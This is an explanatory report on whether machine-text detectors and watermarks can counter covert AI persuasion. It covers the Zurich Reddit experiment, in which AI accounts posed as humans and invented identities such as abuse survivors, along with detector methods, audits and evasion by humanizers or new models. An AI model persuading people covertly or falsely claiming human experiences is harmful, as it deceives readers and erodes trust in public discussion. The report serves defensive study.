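# Can machine-text detectors serve as a defence against covert AI persuasion?

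## Covert AI persuasion and the terms needed to judge a detector

A machine-text detector is a program that estimates, from the wording alone, whether a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) wrote a text. *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a survey by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), lists fraud, misinformation and political propaganda among the reasons for building detectors, along with the more familiar worry of academic dishonesty. Political propaganda is the hardest test for a detector. Can one help protect people from an AI system that argues with them while posing as a human?

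### What counts as covert

Covert AI persuasion is the use of AI-written text to change what people think or do while hiding that a machine wrote it or who is behind it. A shop's chatbot that introduces itself as a chatbot and recommends a more expensive product is persuading openly. Someone who asks a language model to tidy up a letter to the newspaper is still giving their own opinion under their own name, so the letter isn't covert either, though a detector may well flag it. Fraser and colleagues arrange machine text by degree of human involvement, from a story the model invents freely, through an article written to convey a given message, to paraphrase, polishing and joint authorship. This scale doesn't measure honesty, so a propagandist and an honest second-language writer can fall at the same point on it.

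Covertness is also different from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats persuasion as any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as the part of it that bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. A hidden bot may offer true facts and sound arguments, but it still misleads its readers about who is talking. The study makes transparent goals a condition of rational persuasion, so this deception alone would arguably make the bot fail its test. A detector estimates who or what wrote a text and does not measure whether the text is manipulative.

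Detectors cannot defend against covert persuasion by a chatbot, because users already know that a machine is writing and only its aim is hidden. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

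### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Detectors matter more when readers mistake a machine for a person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI pose as human users on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. Members post an opinion for others to argue against and award a mark called a delta to replies that shift their view. The forum bans undisclosed AI text.

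The team's write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. For the "community aligned" condition, the team further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like the forum's regulars. Each post got sixteen draft replies, and a judge model chose the winner through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

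The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team discarded posts that had since disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 for analysis. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. The intervals around the two highest rates overlap almost entirely, so the experiment detected no difference from profiling the poster.

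These results need some caution because they exclude more than half the posts. The comparison with humans was also not randomised, since chance decided which kind of AI reply a post received but the human commenters picked their own threads. A delta records that a poster publicly acknowledged a change of view, and doesn't show what that person believed a month later. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or just under 8 per hundred. That rate differs from the one in these results, presumably because it includes the posts the team left out.

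In many of the replies, the accounts invented personal identities or experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes accounts writing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released. A language model labelled the comments, and people checked samples of the labels. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed a personal identity or experience. Three quarters cited outside sources and 93% contradicted or corrected the poster. Both rates were far higher than earlier studies had found among the forum's human commenters, although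 Jaidka and Ahmed had no human comments from the same threads for comparison. The comments therefore had a recognisable style when viewed together, but according to the write-up, no user ever voiced suspicion that an AI had written them.

The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it. They wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers said they had started 34 accounts and lost 21 within two weeks to shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The other 13 stayed active. A Reddit spokesperson told the trade publication that ran *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the platform had identified most of the accounts before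 the disclosure and that its safety teams look for inauthentic accounts, but this does not imply that anyone tested the prose.

Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, and the moderators filed an ethics complaint. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning and that the university at first held that the findings were too important to suppress. The team then apologised and decided not to publish. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, said in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*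 (Horizons, 2025) that she would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing at which users could withdraw their data.

Another critic, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Losing that trust would be a harm even if the bots changed no one's mind.

It remains unclear how much AI persuasion there is to defend against. Models have become better at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) matched people with human or AI persuaders without telling them which they had. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the study covered nearly 20,000 conversations, and the AI moved views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli also argues that no comparable effect has shown up outside studies, and Kalla's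 small stealth effect is consistent with that doubt.

### What a defence could aim at

Whether a detector works as a defence depends on its purpose. It could deter the operator, which requires a high enough chance of exposure to make the effort not worthwhile. It could remove the content, in which case each false alarm removes something a person wrote. It could warn the reader and leave the text up, which helps only if readers respond to the warning. Or it could help investigators trace an influence operation, an organised campaign to sway a public by deceptive means such as fake accounts. Investigators can tolerate a fair number of wrong leads because they check each one before acting. A lead that arrives a month late may still be useful to them, though it is too late to help a reader who has already been persuaded.

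A *defence layer* here means one imperfect barrier among several. People often hope that a single barrier will be enough, and *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), a paper on watermarks, says they are "still often leaned on as silver-bullet solutions". Adding a second barrier helps only if it stops some texts that the first one misses. Two barriers that each stop half of all covert texts will together let a quarter through if their failures are independent, but half will still get through if the same trick gets the same texts past both.

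### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector usually gives each text a score, and its user picks a threshold above which texts are flagged. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 texts, 50 of them written by a language model, and the detector sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human-written | 19 | 931 | 950 |
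| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so fewer people are falsely accused but the detector misses more machine-written text.

Neither rate tells a moderator how far to trust a flag. That figure is the precision, the share of flagged texts that really are of the kind sought, here 40 of 59, or 68%. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all texts under review that are of that kind, which in the table is 5%. Writing *b* for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

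precision = (TPR × *b*) / (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*)).

With the same detector but a base rate of 1%, the forum would get 8 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones. Precision would fall to 29% only because there would be more human-written texts for each machine-written one.

It also matters what counts as "the kind sought." If only 5 of the 50 machine-written texts were covert persuasion, the rest being polished letters and the like, and the detector caught 4 of those 5, then only 4 of its 59 flags would be on texts the forum was worried about.

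Fraser and colleagues mostly report plain accuracy, the share of all texts sorted correctly, which can make a detector look better than it is. The detector in the table is 97% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often quote AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold, but it averages over all of them, including thresholds at which the detector would wrongly flag a third of human writers. For a defence that acts against people's posts, the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate is more informative, and some of the studies in the survey report that instead.

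### How a language model picks its words

Detectors that examine wording look for traces of how a language model generates text. The model writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. After "The meeting will start at", it might give "nine" a probability of 0.30, "ten" 0.25 and "noon" 0.10, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities.

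Always choosing the most likely token produces repetitive prose, as Fraser and colleagues explain. Sampling from the whole list occasionally produces an absurd word, because the tiny probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens add up. The usual compromise is to sample only from the top of the list. Top-*k* sampling keeps a fixed number of candidates, while nucleus sampling keeps as many as it takes to reach a set total probability, so it keeps more when the probability is spread over more tokens.

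Machine text therefore tends to consist of words that a model finds likely, whereas human writers stray further down the list. A common measure of this is perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens to which a model gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 20 if every token had a probability of one twentieth. Low perplexity is a hint that a machine wrote the text, and is clearest when the model measuring it also wrote it. A moderator seldom knows which model, if any, wrote a stranger's comment.

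### Four defences and a standing objection

Detectors that analyse wording use clues such as perplexity, or learn from labelled examples to distinguish human from machine text. Text watermarks also use token probabilities. The model's provider biases the choice of tokens in a secret pattern, and someone with the key can test for it afterwards. Signed content carries a cryptographic record of where it came from. Proof of personhood, a related method, lets an account show that a real person holds it, ideally without revealing who. Account tracking examines behaviour rather than wording, such as when accounts post and which of them act together.

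Sceptics think that detection from wording must fail as models improve. Language models learn by predicting human text, and the closer their probabilities come to the habits of human writers, the less remains for a detector to find. If machine and human texts followed exactly the same distribution, no detector could do better than an AUROC of 0.5. Fraser and colleagues do not go that far, but they describe detection as a task with "constantly moving goalposts", because new models arrive as soon as researchers can detect the old ones, and people trying to avoid detection adapt as well. The constant citing and contradicting in the Zurich comments suggests that they still differed noticeably from human text, but they came from 2024 models, and the sceptics' claim is about later ones.

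## The case for detecting machine text from its wording

Supporters of wording-based detectors build their case on the fact that these detectors need only the text. A watermark has to be added by whoever runs the model. As Wu, Cheung and colleagues note in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026), that takes privileged access, and someone with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, can leave the watermark out. Signed content identifies only people who choose to sign. If an influence operation runs its own model and signs nothing, an examiner working from the text alone has only the wording to analyse. A detector can do this regardless of which company made the model or whether that company wants to help.

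Supporters also have an answer to the sceptics, who expect the gap between human and machine text to close. Even a small gap adds up over a long text. Wu and colleagues work out how much text the best possible detector would need. Let δ measure how far apart human and machine sentences are (their total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common). Let α be the share of sentences in a machine text that could just as well have come from a person, such as a stock phrase of thanks. If the sentences are independent of one another, the number *n* needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows at least in proportion to

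ln(1/(1 − ε)) / ((1 − α)² × δ²).

Halving δ quadruples the text needed, and so does raising α from zero to one half. Detection therefore gets steadily harder as models approach human writing, but in this analysis it becomes impossible only when δ reaches zero. The result applies to an ideal detector that knows both distributions exactly, whereas real detectors can only estimate the difference between them.

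### Zero-shot tests

Detectors that rely on a language model's probabilities need no labelled examples, so researchers call them zero-shot. The simplest of them computes perplexity, which can also be written as the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A token's surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a scoring model gives that token. If the four tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, their surprises are 0.69, 0.92, 0.69 and 1.39, with a mean of 0.92. The text's perplexity is the exponential of that mean, about 2.5. A second text, whose tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.05, has a mean surprise of 2.60 and a perplexity of about 13.5. A detector that flags every text with a perplexity below 6 would flag the first text but not the second.

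People also write predictable prose, which a detector based on perplexity can mistake for machine text. Parking notices and recipes have low perplexity whoever writes them. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example of a human document on which perplexity fails, because it was in language models' training data and they can predict it almost word for word. A detector can also mistake machine text for human writing. If someone asks a model for a poem about an octopus filing its taxes, the poem will have high perplexity under a scoring model that isn't given the request.

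DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model rewrites short spans at random, perhaps a hundred times, and the detector computes

*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x̃*),

where *x* is the text, *x̃* stands for the altered copies and *p* is the probability that the scoring model gives to the whole passage. In practice the detector also divides this by the spread of the copies' scores. The idea is that a model's output sits near a local peak of its own probability, so almost any alteration makes it less likely, while altering human text raises the probability nearly as often as it lowers it. A parking notice gets a high log *p*(*x*), but so do its altered copies, and the difference stays small. Mitchell and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.95 on fake news articles from a 20-billion-parameter model,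 against 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method.

Writing and scoring a hundred copies of every text is slow. Fast-DetectGPT (Bao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the rewriting. At each position it keeps the real preceding words and considers what else the model might have put there:

score = (log *p*(*x*) − μ) / σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability the passage would have if the model resampled every token, each given the actual words before it. A single pass through the model gives all the probabilities needed. A high score means the passage's words are more probable than those the model would typically have sampled.

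Binoculars (Hans and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar correction with two closely related models, *p* and *q*, and takes a ratio:

*B* = [−(1/*n*) × Σᵢ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ)] / [−(1/*n*) × Σᵢ Σᵥ *q*ᵢ(*v*) ln *p*ᵢ(*v*)].

The numerator is the text's average surprisal under model *p*, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. The denominator is the average surprisal under *p* of the tokens *v* that *q* would generate at the same positions. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that the usual cutoff flags a text when *B* is below 0.85.

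Some invented numbers show what the ratio corrects. A parking notice might have a mean surprise of 1.0 (a perplexity of 2.7) against an expected surprise of 1.0. Its ratio is 1.0, so it passes, although a detector using raw perplexity would have flagged it. The octopus poem might have a mean surprise of 2.4 (a perplexity of 11) against an expected 3.2. Its ratio is 0.75, so the detector flags it. The Declaration of Independence is still wrongly flagged, because nearly every word in it is the model's first choice and its surprise is even lower than the very low value expected.

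Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MGTEVAL*, tested 26 detectors on 200 texts, half written by humans and half by a small Qwen model from Alibaba. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT caught 85% of the machine texts and Binoculars 83%. Plain log-likelihood, which is perplexity in another form, caught only 30%, although its AUROC of 0.94 was close to the other two detectors' 0.96. The original DetectGPT did barely better than guessing, though the very small scoring model used here may have hurt its accuracy, and it took about 40 times as long as Fast-DetectGPT. These figures are rough because, with only about a hundred human texts, a false positive rate of 1% means one text.

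Zero-shot detectors did badly on a harder test. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, used as published with the threshold set for 1% false positives, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version. They ranked machine text above human text only modestly more often than chance, so a different threshold wouldn't have made them reliable. Anyone can run a zero-shot test, and it is clear what the test measures, but the supporters' case now depends on trained classifiers.

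### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to tell human and machine texts apart, without being told which features to look for. Early classifiers had a poor record. OpenAI built one, still a common baseline, by fine-tuning a language model called RoBERTa on the output of its 2019 model GPT-2. In January 2023 it released another for the much better models that had followed. By OpenAI's own figures, this second classifier identified 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July, citing its low accuracy.

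RAID, Dugan and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, explained some of these failures. It holds more than six million machine texts from 11 models in eight kinds of writing, with several sampling settings and a range of deliberate alterations. Detectors that did well on familiar material often failed when the model or sampling method changed, and some could not reach a low false positive rate at any useful threshold. RAID is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023 or earlier. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), Pangram's description of its May 2026 detector, reports 99.26% accuracy on a RAID sample of 66,855 texts. It also warns against relying on published benchmarks because developers can train on them.

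Pangram is the detector that supporters now cite most. Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded the company in 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. They describe the architecture as fairly standard and attribute the improvement to the choice of training examples. They start with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before machine text was common. For some of these, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. *DAMAGE* (2025), which describes the same technique, gives the example of a customer review. The model gets the business, the star rating and the word count, and writes its own review. For an essay, the model first proposes a title for the human original and then writes a new essay under that title. Because the paired texts match in topic and approximate length, the classifier has to learn differences in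 the writing itself.

The company then runs the first version of the classifier on the rest of the human pool. It adds each wrongly flagged document, called a "hard negative", to the training set with a new mirror, and retrains the classifier. Emi and Spero found that most randomly chosen pairs were so easy that the classifier stopped learning before it had gone through the data once. A random sample would also contain few of the unusual human texts that resemble machine writing. The classifier learns more from its mistakes, and because these are all wrongly flagged human documents, the procedure directly targets the false positive rate.

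The following figures all come from the company that sells Pangram. In a test on 1,976 documents, Pangram was 99% accurate, while GPTZero missed 10% of machine texts and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Emi and Spero also tested Pangram on an unfamiliar kind of writing by leaving all email out of its training. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron. After they trained it on all but 1,000 of these emails, it made no errors on those 1,000. They predicted that Pangram would stay accurate as language models improved.

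### Jabarian and Imas's audit

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is a detailed audit of detectors by two University of Chicago researchers outside the industry. Google's cloud research programme and two centres at the university funded the work, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, four language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote another of similar length on the same topic. Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector then scored all the human and machine passages.

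The table gives the results for the three commercial products, in per cent. "Missed" is the rate for whichever of the four models was hardest to detect.

| Genre (mean words) | GPTZero: wrongly flagged / missed | Originality.ai: wrongly flagged / missed | Pangram: wrongly flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80) | 2.4 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Restaurant reviews (133) | 1.0 / 7.0 | 2.2 / 4.5 | 0.8 / 2.0 |
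| Blogs (199) | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0 / 2.1 | 0 / 1.0 |
| News (460) | 1.0 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Résumés (790) | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Novels (967) | 0.5 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0 / 0 |

Short texts are harder for every detector. The figures also overstate every detector's accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector in each genre, choosing the one that gave the largest gap between true and false positive rates on these same passages. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and a forum moderator would have no way to know that. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all genres, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of machine passages, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed between 0.25% and 2.9%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged only 0.1%, but it missed 37%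 of the passages by Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's old detector flagged 95% of the human passages. Pangram's zero errors in 1,992 human passages are still compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 0.15%.

In one of two stress tests, Jabarian and Imas kept only passages of fewer than 50 words. They left out Originality.ai because it did not score some of these. Pangram still wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human passages in any genre. It missed few machine passages, except in news, where it missed 22% of those by Claude Opus 4, probably two texts out of nine. GPTZero missed up to 44% of machine passages. These results are dated, because the version of Pangram that Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pangram 3.1* requires at least 75 words.

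The other stress test used StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewords machine text to read more like a person's. Pangram missed at most 5% of the reworded texts in any genre, and Originality.ai at most 21%. GPTZero missed more than half in most cases and 77% in the worst. The test covered only one commercial tool at its default setting, and text from fine-tuned models or more thorough paraphrasing is harder to detect.

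Detectors are hard to compare because a score of 0.8 from one does not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a policy cap. The user sets the highest acceptable false positive rate, finds the threshold that keeps each detector within it, and compares how much machine text each one misses. For text by Claude Opus 4, the hardest of the four models to detect, the miss rates in per cent were as follows.

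| Cap on false positives | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | GPT-2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35 | 23 | 100 | 99.7 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 14 | 2.9 | 99.5 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 96.8 |

With the false-positive rate capped at 0.5%, which allows about ten wrongly flagged passages in this corpus, only Pangram still caught nearly all the machine text. GPTZero caught none at that cap because its scores bunch at the extremes, and about 14 human passages apparently get the same top score as most of the machine text. No threshold can separate the two, so GPTZero can only get its false-positive rate below 0.7% by flagging nothing. At a cap of 1%, it works well.

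Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their corpus is too small to test it, since a single error among 1,992 passages is 0.05%. None of their genres resembles the political arguments that the Zurich accounts posted on Reddit under invented identities. They expected their results to become outdated quickly and called for regular audits, similar to bank stress tests.

### Tests on the models of 2026

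Several teams have since repeated the exercise with newer models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before 2022 by 99 published authors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 machine passages from plain prompts of a few words. Pangram made no errors. GPTZero flagged no human passages and missed two machine passages. Originality.ai missed one machine passage but wrongly flagged 19 human ones, 16 of them fiction. All three detectors did worse when the models imitated a particular author. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, included a smaller test on 200 human texts from RAID and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Pangram and GPTZero classified all 400 correctly.

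Outsiders can't inspect how these products work, and published descriptions of GPTZero differ. Epoch AI describes it as relying on perplexity and on how much the surprise varies through a text, whereas *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier trained on human and machine text. GPTZero's results are evidence that perplexity still works in expert hands if Epoch AI is right, but not if the product is a trained classifier. Either way, only a few products get good results. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing while others fail on every single text* covers a 2026 test by the American writers' organisation in which some detectors got every human text wrong.

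The strongest figures again come from the seller. According to The Decoder's report on the release of Pangram 4, the company says the detector catches 99.66% of machine text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* adds that the false positive rate comes from a million English web texts. That sample is large enough to measure so low a rate, unlike the samples in the outside tests.

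*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check. The team includes Pangram's co-founder, Bradley Emi, and the others mostly work at universities. They drew on 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English human texts whose origin the team could trust.

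Ordinary chatbot models can also judge whether a machine wrote a text, without special training or web access. Early studies found them worse at this than trained detectors, but in September 2026 the evaluator Vals AI showed that two new models could compete with commercial detectors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram's 97%, with one false positive. In 2024 this approach hardly worked. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o judged 55% of texts correctly, which is about chance, while the best model of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 94%. Across 61 models, accuracy at this task rose almost in step with general ability. This is awkward for the sceptics, because better models have so far also been better at detecting machine text. Chatbots can also quote the phrases they based their judgement on, so a moderator can check the reasoning before acting.

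Some of that reasoning is poor. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date from before language models existed. When it argued this way about machine-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy at judging who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. An operator could presumably plant such dates, but replacing every year in 190 documents with 2026 changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt twice.

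Desai and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify which laboratory's model had written a text. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right laboratory for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for no more than 35% of texts by models from eight other laboratories. Investigators tracing an influence operation could use these identifications as leads, although they are least reliable for the open-weight models that a careful operator might prefer.

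Institutions have begun to act on detectors' results. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that the newsletter platform Substack uses the detector Pangram. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram to screen one track of its 2026 submissions and rejected 178 of them (18.4% of the track) without review.

Their own results show why such screening can still miss most of its targets. Each of the 23 model versions in their study condensed abstracts into key points, then expanded these into new abstracts. They ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 400 rewrites per version and on 5,000 human abstracts. It flagged only one human abstract, but it labelled as fully human 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. It missed these rewrites even though nobody had tried to disguise them.

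Nakajima and Mizuno also trained classifiers to see what happens when a new model appears. Classifiers trained on the same version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites, at a 1% false positive rate. Classifiers trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Detection therefore dropped suddenly, and a detector's age was a poor guide to its reliability.

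Retraining helps, but it involves a trade-off between missing machine text and wrongly flagging human text. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised classifiers together and flagged an abstract if any one of them did, they caught nearly all the machine text but wrongly flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged 0.8% but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Adjusting the 23 classifiers' thresholds jointly gave the best compromise. It produced about as few false flags as the single classifier and missed one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

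*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), for which Pangram supplied free use of its software, found a similar lag with text that a model had written from scratch. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram 3.2 classified 66 of 100 plainly prompted GPT-5.4 abstracts as fully human, though it did much better after an update in May. Emi and Spero's 2024 prediction thus holds only if the company keeps retraining, and a covert persuader who adopts each new model on release can often evade the detector for weeks. Accuracy also depends on subject matter. When *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on text extracted from PDFs, it caught just 32% of machine-written mathematical proofs, though propagandists are unlikely to write proofs.

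Pangram made no errors on human text in three of these tests and one error in 5,000 in another. Its miss rate on machine text ranged from zero to 80%, depending on the model and the kind of writing. A flag is therefore strong evidence that a machine produced the wording, at least for long passages of ordinary prose, but the absence of a flag proves very little. The low false positive rate was measured mostly on writing that predates chatbots. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram classified as human, and nobody can be sure which of the two was right. The risk of a false flag also differs between groups of writers, including people who write in a second language.

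### When a person drafts and a model edits

Most of these tests use texts that are wholly human or wholly machine-made, but many real texts are a mix of the two. Pangram introduced its third generation of detectors partly because users increasingly write their own draft and then ask a model to correct the grammar, change the tone or rearrange the argument. A label of "mixed" doesn't distinguish a paragraph with a few commas moved from one that a model has doubled in length. The newer detectors therefore score how much a model contributed to the text. Masrour and colleagues describe a scale on which scores up to 0.25 count as human, up to 0.5 as lightly assisted, up to 0.75 as moderately assisted and anything higher as AI.

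It's tempting to read a score of 0.5 as a 50% chance that a machine wrote the text, or as a finding that it wrote half. Neither reading is correct. As eesel AI explains, Pangram 4 computes

score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted).

The detector gives a score of 0.5 both when it confidently classifies a text as written by a person with a model's help and when it gives even odds that the text is entirely human or entirely machine-written. A moderator would want to treat these cases very differently. The detector divides long documents into segments, and a user may count segments instead of using the score. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* does this and classes a book as containing substantial AI text if Pangram labels more than a quarter of its segments as something other than human.

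Researchers don't agree on how much editing turns human writing into machine writing. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including one set in which the model typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram applies the label "AI-assisted" only above a certain amount of change. The team therefore left Pangram's results on edited texts out of the comparison. Two accurate detectors can disagree about the same letter because they use different definitions, and a platform that adopts a detector also adopts its definition.

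Desai and colleagues also separate a text's prose from its ideas, meaning the claims, events and structure that its author chose. The propagandist with talking points and the second-language writer with a polished letter again fall into the same category, human ideas in AI prose. The best chatbot models recognised the prose as a machine's in about 80% of such texts. If a person instead rewrites a model's argument in their own words, a prose detector will label the text human, which is correct for the prose but not for the ideas. The leading closed models recognised the ideas as a machine's in 30% to 98% of such texts. The texts were stories, so it isn't clear that political arguments would give the same results.

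Fraser and colleagues observe that machine text generally gets harder to detect as a person contributes more to it, but that this also takes the person more time and effort. This supports the case for detectors, because someone who wants to post thousands of comments a day will be drawn to automatic generation from a short prompt, which produces the kind of text that detectors catch most reliably.

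## The case for watermarking text as it is generated

A classifier may need retraining before it recognises a new model's text. A text watermark is a secret pattern that the company running a model adds to the model's word choices, so it is present from the model's first day.

Supporters value watermarks partly because the test doesn't depend on AI prose looking different from human prose. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text watermark, share the sceptics' worry that this difference may shrink as models improve. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, express the same worry as a limit. If *d* is the total variation distance between human and machine texts, no detector can have an AUROC above

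1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2.

At a distance of 0.2, for example, the ceiling is 0.68. A watermark increases this distance for anyone who holds the key, even if the text reads exactly like a person's.

The other advantage of watermarking is that the tester can calculate how often the test will wrongly flag human text. Someone writing without the key can match its pattern only by chance, with the same odds as in coin tosses. The makers of a classifier can only measure their rate of false alarms on samples of human writing.

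### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early method in 2023. Before the model picks a token, the software feeds the secret key and the preceding token into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number determines which tokens are "green" and which are "red", so the split changes from one position to the next. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes a simple version in which the model may use only green tokens. This can spoil a sentence when the only sensible next word is red, so the usual version keeps red tokens available and makes green ones more likely.

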